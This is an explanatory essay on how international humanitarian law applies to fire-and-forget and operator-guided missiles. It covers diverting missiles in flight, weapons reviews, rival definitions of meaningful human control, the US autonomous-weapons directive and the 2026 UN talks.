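The ICRC's online casebook lists considerations that affect what is feasible, including the safety of the attacker's own forces, the available alternatives and the need to save some weapons for later. Price matters mainly because a force has fewer missiles of an expensive type. Even the United States runs short of munitions. On 19 November 2026, its Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, published a report on how the Pentagon could address the shortages, according to USNI News.

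Suppose a battery has four missiles it can stop after launch and 20 fire-and-forget ones. If today's target is a tank in an empty field and tomorrow's is in a village, saving the four for the village protects more civilians. The ICRC expressly accepts this reason, since a later target may be more dangerous for civilians or more important militarily. But it is a weak justification for firing a fire-and-forget missile into the village while keeping all four for some unspecified future battle.

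Risk to the firing crew needs the same kind of comparison. The ICRC weighs the extra protection for the attacker's forces against the extra danger to civilians. Watching the missile for another 27 seconds adds little risk for a gunner hidden behind a hill, but a gunner whom a tank crew has just seen could die in that time. Schmitt and King, discussing a related problem, write that soldiers are not entitled to fight without risk at civilians' expense, but need not take unwarranted risks to spare them.

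Whether the duty requires a missile that can be stopped can change as equipment improves. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* notes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new ways of gathering and combining information. If a new version of a missile lets the gunner guide it from a shelter 500 metres away, danger to the gunner is no longer much of a reason to use fire-and-forget.

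The third premise is the easiest to get wrong, because the ability to divert a missile is only one factor in civilian harm. In the earlier example, civilians arrived during 4 of 100 flights, and operators diverted half of those missiles in time. If each diversion saves three people, that comes to 0.04 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.06 lives per launch, or about one life for every 17 missiles. But if the operator-guided missile also has a bigger warhead that kills one extra bystander in every ten launches, the smaller fire-and-forget missile kills fewer civilians overall. Diversion would also save almost nobody on a two-second flight, because the operator would have so little time to react.

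The argument for requiring a missile that can be stopped is strongest when one missile offers both modes, as Spike LR2 does. The warhead, price and stocks are the same whichever mode the gunner picks, and the main drawback of staying in control is that it takes time and can leave the gunner exposed. A gunner in cover who fires a single Spike into a village in fire-and-forget mode, and then looks away from a working screen, has given up an available precaution. The gunner would need a good reason, such as a second target that is about to kill someone.

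The duty to cancel in Article 57(2)(b) binds only people who are able to cancel, so it creates no duty to own a missile with a data link. That limit does not refute the argument, which rests on the separate duty to choose weapons well. Planners make that choice before launch, when they can still pick any weapon in their arsenal.

### When nobody can recall the missile

A Javelin gunner does not break the duty to cancel an attack if a bus arrives while the missile is in flight, because nobody can divert it. Whether the gunner acted lawfully therefore depends on the decision to fire.

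The decision to launch a missile that can't be recalled has to account for the whole flight, because the treaty covers the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause, including harm to people who are likely to arrive before impact. If people pass a target on a road at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that somebody arrives is about 3 percent during a 20-second flight and 39 percent during a five-minute flight. A commander who launches such a missile on the longer flight can't defend the attack by saying that the road was empty at launch.

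Quéguiner also writes that if time has passed since the planners checked the target, the attacker must update the information before attacking. The flight time of a missile that cannot be recalled adds to that delay, and no update can help after launch. To meet the same standard, a crew may have to wait for the road to close, choose a shorter flight, use a smaller warhead or not fire.

The law still applies to a fire-and-forget missile, but a duty that can only be carried out before launch protects fewer people. A careful commander can allow for passers-by who come every ten minutes, but not for a bus that has left its usual route. If the bus arrives after a lawful launch, its passengers may die without anyone having broken a rule, even though an operator with a working link to the missile and a few seconds might have saved them.

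### Where a diverted missile may land

The law becomes harder to apply once a crew diverts a missile. Suppose the operator steers it into an empty car park. The treaty protects civilian objects as well as people, and it counts every object that is not a military objective as civilian, so aiming an attack at the car park would be unlawful, however good the reason. Read literally, the rules require the crew to call off the attack but forbid them to steer the missile almost anywhere it can reach.

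Schmitt and King answer that diverting the missile continues the original attack, because the aircraft, the weapon and the people controlling it are the same, and the crew is guiding the missile away from a point. They add that if the diversion counted as a new attack on civilians, it would be a war crime to save a crowd by sending the missile where fewer people are at risk.

Adil Haque, a law professor, agrees with the result but thinks the explanation would excuse far too much. In Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic*, he imagines an operator who launches a missile at a lawful target, learns that a beloved cultural figure is within range, and redirects the missile to kill that person and demoralise the enemy population. The aircraft, weapon and crew are the same, but this is plainly an unlawful attack on a civilian. In Haque's second example, the operator switches to a more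 valuable military target and knowingly causes excessive civilian harm. That is also plainly unlawful, so the new point of impact must matter.

Haque proposes that a humanitarian diversion ends the attack. The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and an operator who is only trying to spare civilians is no longer acting against the adversary. Haque compares this with a pilot whose damaged jet is going to crash. The pilot is not attacking whatever the jet hits if he turns towards the least populated area he can find, but he begins a new attack if he steers it at an enemy barracks.

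Diverting the missile to the empty car park is lawful on both accounts. Schmitt and King consider the diversion part of the attack the crew launched against a military target, while Haque considers that attack over and the car park just the place where the missile lands, not a target.

Now suppose the missile can't reach empty ground. It is heading for a place where it would kill 20 civilians, and the operator can divert it to a street where it would kill two. Schmitt and King would allow this, and they doubt that an attacker could avoid a duty to do it when the harm is significantly lower. But if the original attack is still under way, the proportionality rule still applies, and the operator has given up the only target that could justify two deaths. They are right that the opposite result would be absurd, but that doesn't explain how the diversion satisfies the proportionality rule.

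Haque's explanation is that the proportionality rule limits the harm an attacker may do in pursuit of an advantage, and this crew is no longer pursuing one. He says the crew must still avoid or minimise harm in how it ends the attack, so choosing the street would be unlawful if an empty field were also within reach.

In the third case, four of the attacker's own soldiers unexpectedly walk up to the target, and the operator can save them only by diverting the missile to a street with civilians. Schmitt and King apply proportionality afresh, weighing the soldiers' survival, as the new military advantage, against the harm to civilians in the street. They ask what a reasonable commander would do rather than simply counting lives, because the law has always given great weight to protecting one's own forces.

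Haque also wants proportionality to apply here, because otherwise a crew could send the missile towards a great many civilians to save very few soldiers on a routine mission. But the rule covers only attacks, and he has just said that the attack is over, so he extends the rule to the way an attack ends. This is the most strained part of his account, since the rule now applies if the crew acts to save soldiers but not if it acts to save civilians. When both are near the target and the operator has three seconds to decide, it may be impossible to establish which motive the operator acted on.

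Haque was not sure of his solution. He ended by conceding that the legal duties may really conflict, and that lawyers might have to decide which one prevails instead of defining the duties so that they don't conflict.

CCDCOE's later case study takes that view. In its example, a state learns while its missile is in flight that the target is a civilian home, and diverts the missile to an empty car park. The case study treats this as cancelling one attack and starting another, because the state knowingly redirected the missile and knew it would explode there. It rejects Haque's reliance on motive because motive could become an easy excuse for other violence. The state therefore appears to have broken the ban on attacking civilian objects by doing what the duty to cancel required. The case study suggests giving the attacker a legal defence or narrowing the definition of a civilian object, but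 does not develop either idea.

Van Benthem (2021), in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces*, examines a defender who takes over an incoming missile and sends it back. She also considers this an attack. The defender can avoid a conflict between its duties because it must protect its own population only as far as is feasible, which she reads as excluding unlawful acts. She recognises a real conflict for an attacker, whom Article 57 requires to cancel the attack. Article 57(5) makes that conflict worse because it rules out reading the article as permission to attack civilians or civilian objects.

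Armed forces' statements about diversions fit Haque's account better than the others. NATO told a press briefing in April 1999 about a pilot who noticed a church near the radar site he was attacking and steered his weapon into some woods. On a literal reading, those woods were a civilian object, but NATO presented the story as an example of care. The American manual lists redirecting a munition as an example of suspending or cancelling an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack continues. Schmitt and King themselves describe the diversion as complying with the duty to cancel. No state seems to have said publicly which legal theory it accepts.

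The CCDCOE reading could also give crews firing laser-guided missiles a legal incentive to take the more dangerous option. A crew that moves the beam to an empty car park might break the law, because it has chosen to hit a civilian object. A crew that switches the beam off might avoid that risk because it has chosen no object, even though it no longer controls where the missile lands. This is a good reason to adopt either Haque's view or the legal defence the case study mentions.

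The theories matter less when a crew has planned ahead. If the planners have marked an empty field and the operator steers the missile into it, the only fault, even under the strictest reading, is the damage to the field. The main disagreement is about towns, where every place the missile could reach has people in it.

### What a weapons review should ask

A state can deal with some of these problems before it buys the missile. Article 36 of the Protocol requires parties to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". According to the ICRC's guide to such reviews, the duty applies when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

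An ICRC factsheet adds that states must review existing weapons again after modifying them, and should examine weapons they plan to export. Fitting Brimstone with a laser seeker was such a modification, and so is an update that lets a drone finish its attack after losing contact, even if the hardware stays the same. Reviewers must also consider the rules on conducting attacks, including the ban on weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

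No guide seems to set out separate questions for each control mode, but these follow from the ways in which the modes fail:

| Control mode | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|
| Path calculated before launch | How far does the missile miss if the target brakes or turns, and what lies beyond it? |
| Lock on one object before launch | How often does the tracker slip onto something else in traffic or smoke? How long is the longest flight? |
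| Search for a target | How often does the software accept civilian objects of the kinds found where crews will use it? How tightly can they limit the search, and what happens if it finds nothing? |
| Operator with a camera and link | How often do ordinary operators notice a newly arrived civilian in time? How many missiles does each one watch? What does the missile do if the link fails? |
| Laser held on the target | How wide is the spot at full range, and where does the missile go if the beam stops? |

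An enemy might take control of a missile through its link to the operator. CCDCOE's case study argues that feasible precautions could include protecting the control system against hacking, although it finds no explicit state practice to support this. A reviewer who concludes that a missile's attack can be aborted should therefore also ask who else might be able to send the missile commands.

A legal review needs to assess each of a missile's modes separately. A reviewer might approve a searching mode for use against a located tank column in open country but forbid it on a public road. Trials should use soldiers with ordinary training and realistic pictures, because a test pilot who knows that a bus is coming will divert the missile more often than a tired gunner who does not. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and they rarely do, so outsiders usually cannot tell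 whether reviewers considered these issues.

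## Which modes leave meaningful human control

A crew can obey every rule on attacks while firing a missile that nobody can stop after launch. Some campaigners, governments and scholars therefore want a further standard, called meaningful human control. They broadly agree that a person should have such control over the use of force, but disagree about what it requires. The strictest definitions would rule out missiles that armies have fired for decades.

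### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013, in a paper on British policy towards "killer robots". A minister had just assured Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. The group replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what counted as control, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The focus on individual attacks matters because a commander who approves a month of air strikes controls the campaign but may know nothing about the attack that hits a particular house.

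Richard Moyes, one of the group's founders, later explained why "control" needed an adjective. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, takes part in the attack but does not control it in any useful sense. His paper *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) lists four requirements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
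- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The third requirement is hard for fire-and-forget missiles to meet, because nobody can intervene after launch. Moyes did not specify how long a missile can fly without possible intervention before this becomes unacceptable.

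### What control might require

The International Committee of the Red Cross concentrates on limiting the weapon. Its 2021 position covers weapons that select and strike targets by matching sensor data to a general profile, so that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target. It wants states to ban such weapons if their effects are unpredictable or if they target people. The committee repeated both demands in November 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). For the rest, it proposes a combination of limits:

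- on the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as warships;
- on how long, over how large an area and on what scale a weapon operates;
- on the situations in which crews use it, for example only where there are no civilians;
- on how people and machines work together, so that somebody can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

The older a crew's information about a target's position, the larger the area the missile has to search. Suppose the target is a warship that can sail at 20 knots in any direction. After five minutes it is within about 3 kilometres of its last known position, and after 20 minutes within about 12. The search area grows 16-fold, from 30 to 480 square kilometres. If merchant ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 100 square kilometres, the chance that the area contains none falls from 74 percent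 to less than 1 percent.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Horowitz and Scharre put more weight on what the person firing the weapon knows. They set three conditions. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers must have tested the weapon, and operators must have the training to control it effectively. None of these conditions requires a way to stop the weapon after launch. Horowitz and Scharre were wary of any definition that most weapons in history would fail, because it would be of little use for identifying what autonomy changes.

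*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, looks at the whole system of people and machines. It draws on a theory of moral responsibility in which control means responding to reasons. Its tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a crew fires because the road is empty, a system that meets this condition changes what it does when the road fills up. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designed or used the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result.

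The tracking condition does not require a person to intervene. A missile that turned away by itself when a child appeared would satisfy it better than a camera-guided missile whose operator was looking at another screen.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object to the word "control". They argue that the word implies machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer to build on mission command, in which a leader states the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to proceed. Its four functions are establishing intent, assigning roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress.

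This describes how armed forces manage people better than how they use missiles. A corporal ordered to destroy a tank can stop when a bus pulls up, because he knows the order was not meant to kill its passengers. A Javelin missile cannot do that. Its gunner can satisfy the first three functions before launch, but nobody can act on what they see during the flight. Hepworth and colleagues also want to secure the military advantages they think the idea of control holds back, but that was never Article 36's purpose.

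### What the American directive requires

US policy also avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this means a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive does not require manual control or a human in the loop.

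Officials and analysts still use the phrase "in the loop" to describe the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Before the policy was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in it. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses that label for semi-autonomous weapons, including fire-and-forget missiles. In a 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

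The directive classifies fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch missiles as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a specific target or group of targets and the crew uses tactics meant to keep any other target out of the seeker's view when it switches on. It classifies weapons that can select their own targets as autonomous.

An anti-ship missile can therefore count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether the crew fires it at a warship they have located or at any warship in a given area of sea. If a weapon has an autonomous mode, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before the armed forces field it, unless it qualifies for an exemption or a waiver. Weapons with only semi-autonomous modes do not need this extra review.

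The category can also become unclear during a flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover. The directive does not explain whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. An anti-ship missile sent at a flotilla raises the same problem if the ships split up and one heads into a shipping lane.

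Another rule, similar to the Red Cross committee's limits, requires testing and training to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A missile without a link cannot get that input, so it must end the attack by itself, as Brimstone does when it finds no target in its kill box. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" such results, so "sufficient confidence" is a softer standard.

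The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser- and wire-guided ones. A Spike that the operator steers by hand would presumably be exempt. When the operator marks a target for the tracker to follow, Spike fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Neither the exemption nor the definition sets a minimum picture quality or a minimum time for the operator to judge the picture.

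On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. There seems to be no public report of the update, although the Pentagon may have issued it quietly. Congress requires the Pentagon to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any change. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has revealed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

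### Four missiles under six standards

Suppose a Javelin gunner clearly sees a tank, locks the seeker on it and fires. Now suppose a ship's crew fires an anti-ship missile that has no data link into waters that merchant ships also use, to search a set area for a warship the crew located earlier.

The other two cases involve a Spike fired over a hill at coordinates, so nobody sees the target until it appears on the missile's camera. In the first, the operator recognises a tank and marks it ten seconds before impact. In the second, the picture is so poor that the operator marks a warm blur one second before impact. None of the standards includes a ruling on these cases, so the verdicts in the table come from applying each standard to them.

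| Standard | Javelin locked on a visible tank | Anti-ship missile searching a box | Spike, ten seconds | Spike, one second, poor picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably, though nobody can intervene | Doubtful: the crew cannot be sure which ship it will hit, or intervene | Yes | No: the operator acts without understanding |
| Red Cross committee | Outside its definition, because the gunner picks the target | Only within tight limits, and supervision in flight is missing | Outside its definition | Outside its definition, if marking a blur counts as choosing |
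| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, with a trained gunner | Yes, if the crew knows what else is in the box | Yes | No, unless the crew knew enough before launch |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracing yes; tracking only until the scene changes | Tracing perhaps; tracking weak, because it follows echoes | Yes, through the operator | Tracking no; tracing perhaps to whoever approved the shot |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Mostly, but nobody can act on changes | Mostly, if the commander set clear limits | Yes | On paper, but monitoring achieves nothing |
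| Department of Defense | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous if tactics isolate the chosen ship, otherwise autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |

The standards disagree most about the one-second Spike shot. The American categories depend on who selects the target, and an operator marked this one, so the shot gets the same label as the one with ten seconds. The category doesn't rule the shot out, though the directive's broader demand for appropriate judgement might. Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre care about what the operator knew when marking the target, and this operator knew almost nothing. The operator had less control with a camera and a working link than the Javelin gunner had with neither. If the Spike crew had seen the tank and locked on before launch, the poor picture would matter much less, and they would have had about as much control as the Javelin gunner.

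Javelin satisfies Horowitz and Scharre's account because the gunner made an informed, conscious decision to fire, regardless of what happens after launch. Under the philosophers' account, control weakens as soon as a bus arrives on the road, because neither the missile nor the gunner can respond to it. If the road stays empty, the two accounts agree.

Whether the crew firing an anti-ship missile has meaningful control depends on what "informed" means. The crew that hit the *Jag Vivek*, in waters the US Navy said it had closed, may have had good reasons to believe that only the target hulk was in view. If good reasons are enough, the crew had meaningful control, even though the missile hit the wrong ship and killed a sailor. If the information also has to be true, the crew lost control without knowing it when the freighter entered the area. Horowitz and Scharre's wording, which asks for enough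 information to ensure that the attack is lawful, is closer to the stricter reading, which a crew can never be certain it meets.

A fixed minimum decision time would be easier to apply. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. It argues that an operator with less time can end up "rubber-stamping" what the machine proposes. The proposal would not apply to these Spikes, but its minimum is a useful comparison. If delay and reaction take two seconds and moving the missile clear takes another two, the first operator has six seconds to decide, which meets the minimum, while the second operator's command would arrive too late.

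The number of seconds an operator has is a poor measure of control on its own, though. An operator learns more from one glance at a clear picture than from five seconds of a blurred one, and a Javelin gunner who has watched a tank for two minutes before firing has had all the time they need to identify it. An operator can also use the full five seconds only to agree with the machine, as people who trust an automated aid often do.

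### Bullets cannot be recalled either

Someone who takes Moyes's demand for timely intervention strictly could argue that controlling something means being able to change what it does. On this view, nobody controls a fire-and-forget missile at the moment it kills, because nobody can change what it does after launch.

The usual reply is that nobody can recall a bullet, an arrow or a thrown stone either, yet a soldier who aims at a particular enemy and hits him clearly controlled the shot. If control required the power to stop a weapon in flight, nearly every weapon soldiers have used would fail the test, so the test would not identify a new danger.

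The reply shows that the argument proves too much, but the reply relies on the bullet's short flight. A rifle bullet takes about half a second to travel 350 metres. On a road where someone passes the target every ten minutes on average, the chance that anyone arrives in that half second is less than one in a thousand, compared with 39 percent during a five-minute missile flight. The soldier's view of the scene is still accurate when the bullet arrives, but the view that justified launching an anti-ship missile may be out of date by the time the missile does.

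The difference must involve more than flight time, because an artillery shell can fly for over a minute and few people claim that gunners have no control over it. A shell lands near its aim point whatever arrives there in the meantime, so the gunners know which area is in danger. A searching missile can turn towards a vessel that has just arrived several kilometres away, so a fishing boat that sails into the search box may be in danger anywhere inside it. A shell would endanger the boat only near the aim point.

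Defenders of fire-and-forget can accept both points and still reject the conclusion, because a crew can make up for the lack of control in flight by choosing carefully where to fire. If no other vessel is within an hour's sailing of a warship, a decision made five minutes before impact is as good as one made at the last moment. The same decision is much riskier in a shipping lane, where another ship could come near the target before the missile arrives.

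The bullet comparison also overlooks mistakes that the attacker discovers after firing. A soldier may realise that the man he shot at is carrying a pipe, not a launcher, but the bullet is in flight for only half a second and nobody can build one that can be called back. A missile crew may have minutes to notice such a mistake, and several armies already own missiles that an operator can divert. Someone can be held accountable for choosing not to use that ability, apart from any legal duty to call off an attack.

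A missile can therefore be under meaningful human control even if no one can control it after launch. But the decision to launch does less to determine what the missile hits as the flight gets longer, the scene gets busier and the seeker gets more freedom to choose. By these measures, NLAW is close to a bullet, Javelin is somewhat further from one, and a missile searching a shipping lane is very different.

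### Control in the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, thinks much of this debate focuses on the wrong person. Her paper *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes an F-16 pilot sent to drop a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target. Other people have already chosen and checked the target, estimated the harm to civilians, selected the bomb and supplied the coordinates. The pilot may release the bomb through cloud without seeing the target. Judged alone, the pilot has little control over what the bomb does, even though the bomb has no software that selects targets.

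Ekelhof concludes that control lies in the whole targeting process. NATO's targeting cycle starts with the commander's objectives, moves through target development, weapons analysis, the commander's decision and the mission itself, and ends with an assessment of the results. People make judgements at each stage, and the pilot's is only one of them. To find out whether an anti-ship missile is under meaningful control, you would ask how the navy tracked the ship, who checked the merchant traffic, who set the size of the missile's search area and what the person at the launch console could see.

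Many of the worst errors fit her account. At Kabul and in the attack on the World Central Kitchen convoy, the people who fired had live video, and the decisive mistakes were about who was in the cars. Better control would have meant getting the charity's vehicle list to the brigade rather than lengthening the missile's flight.

But the convoy also shows the weakness of control shared among many people, because each part of an organisation can do its job while nobody has the full picture. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States holds that accountability after a strike stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapons. That satisfies much of the tracing condition, but it does not establish that any of those people could have prevented the mistake, because someone can be held accountable for a strike they had no means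 to stop.

Ekelhof's argument is also stronger for planned attacks than for hurried ones. A team can study a bunker for weeks but can make only a fraction of the same checks on a truck that appears for three minutes. If the missile has no data link, the checks that protect people near the target end at launch, however careful they were.

Automation could weaken human control within the targeting process itself. According to NDTV, the unpublished American targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" and that AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. Ekelhof's reasoning implies that if software finds the target, estimates the civilian harm and recommends the weapon, much of the human control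 is lost before an operator starts guiding the missile. An operator with ten seconds and a good picture could still steer the missile away from a bus, but could not redo that earlier work.

### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Hepworth and colleagues note that the expert group that meets under the treaty has replaced the term "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the new term, the amount of control can vary with the weapon and the place.

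The group has worked from a rolling text, a draft that its chair revises after each round of talks. The May 2025 version describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks. It would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and set rules for others, such as limits on targets, duration and area. Later drafts may have changed the wording.

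UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on one. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.

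The delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November after overnight talks. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross committee regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations a month earlier. In the General Assembly, unlike in Geneva, a majority can overrule a few powerful states, although it cannot force them to join a treaty.

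The conference's president, Julien Thoeni, said the mandate would help determine which weapons states should ban and which they could permit under regulation. How the rules apply to missiles already in service depends largely on the meaning of "select". Under the May 2025 wording, Javelin would probably fall outside the rules because the gunner selects the tank, and so would a Spike whose operator marks the target. An anti-ship missile that picks one echo from several seems to fall inside them, even if its design is decades old. It might still be allowed, since a navy could meet limits on area and duration by keeping the search area small and the search short. But states that own such missiles have an incentive to argue that the crew made the selection before launch, as the American directive already allows. If that reading prevails, a person would be considered to have chosen the target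 even when the missile homes on a freighter by mistake.
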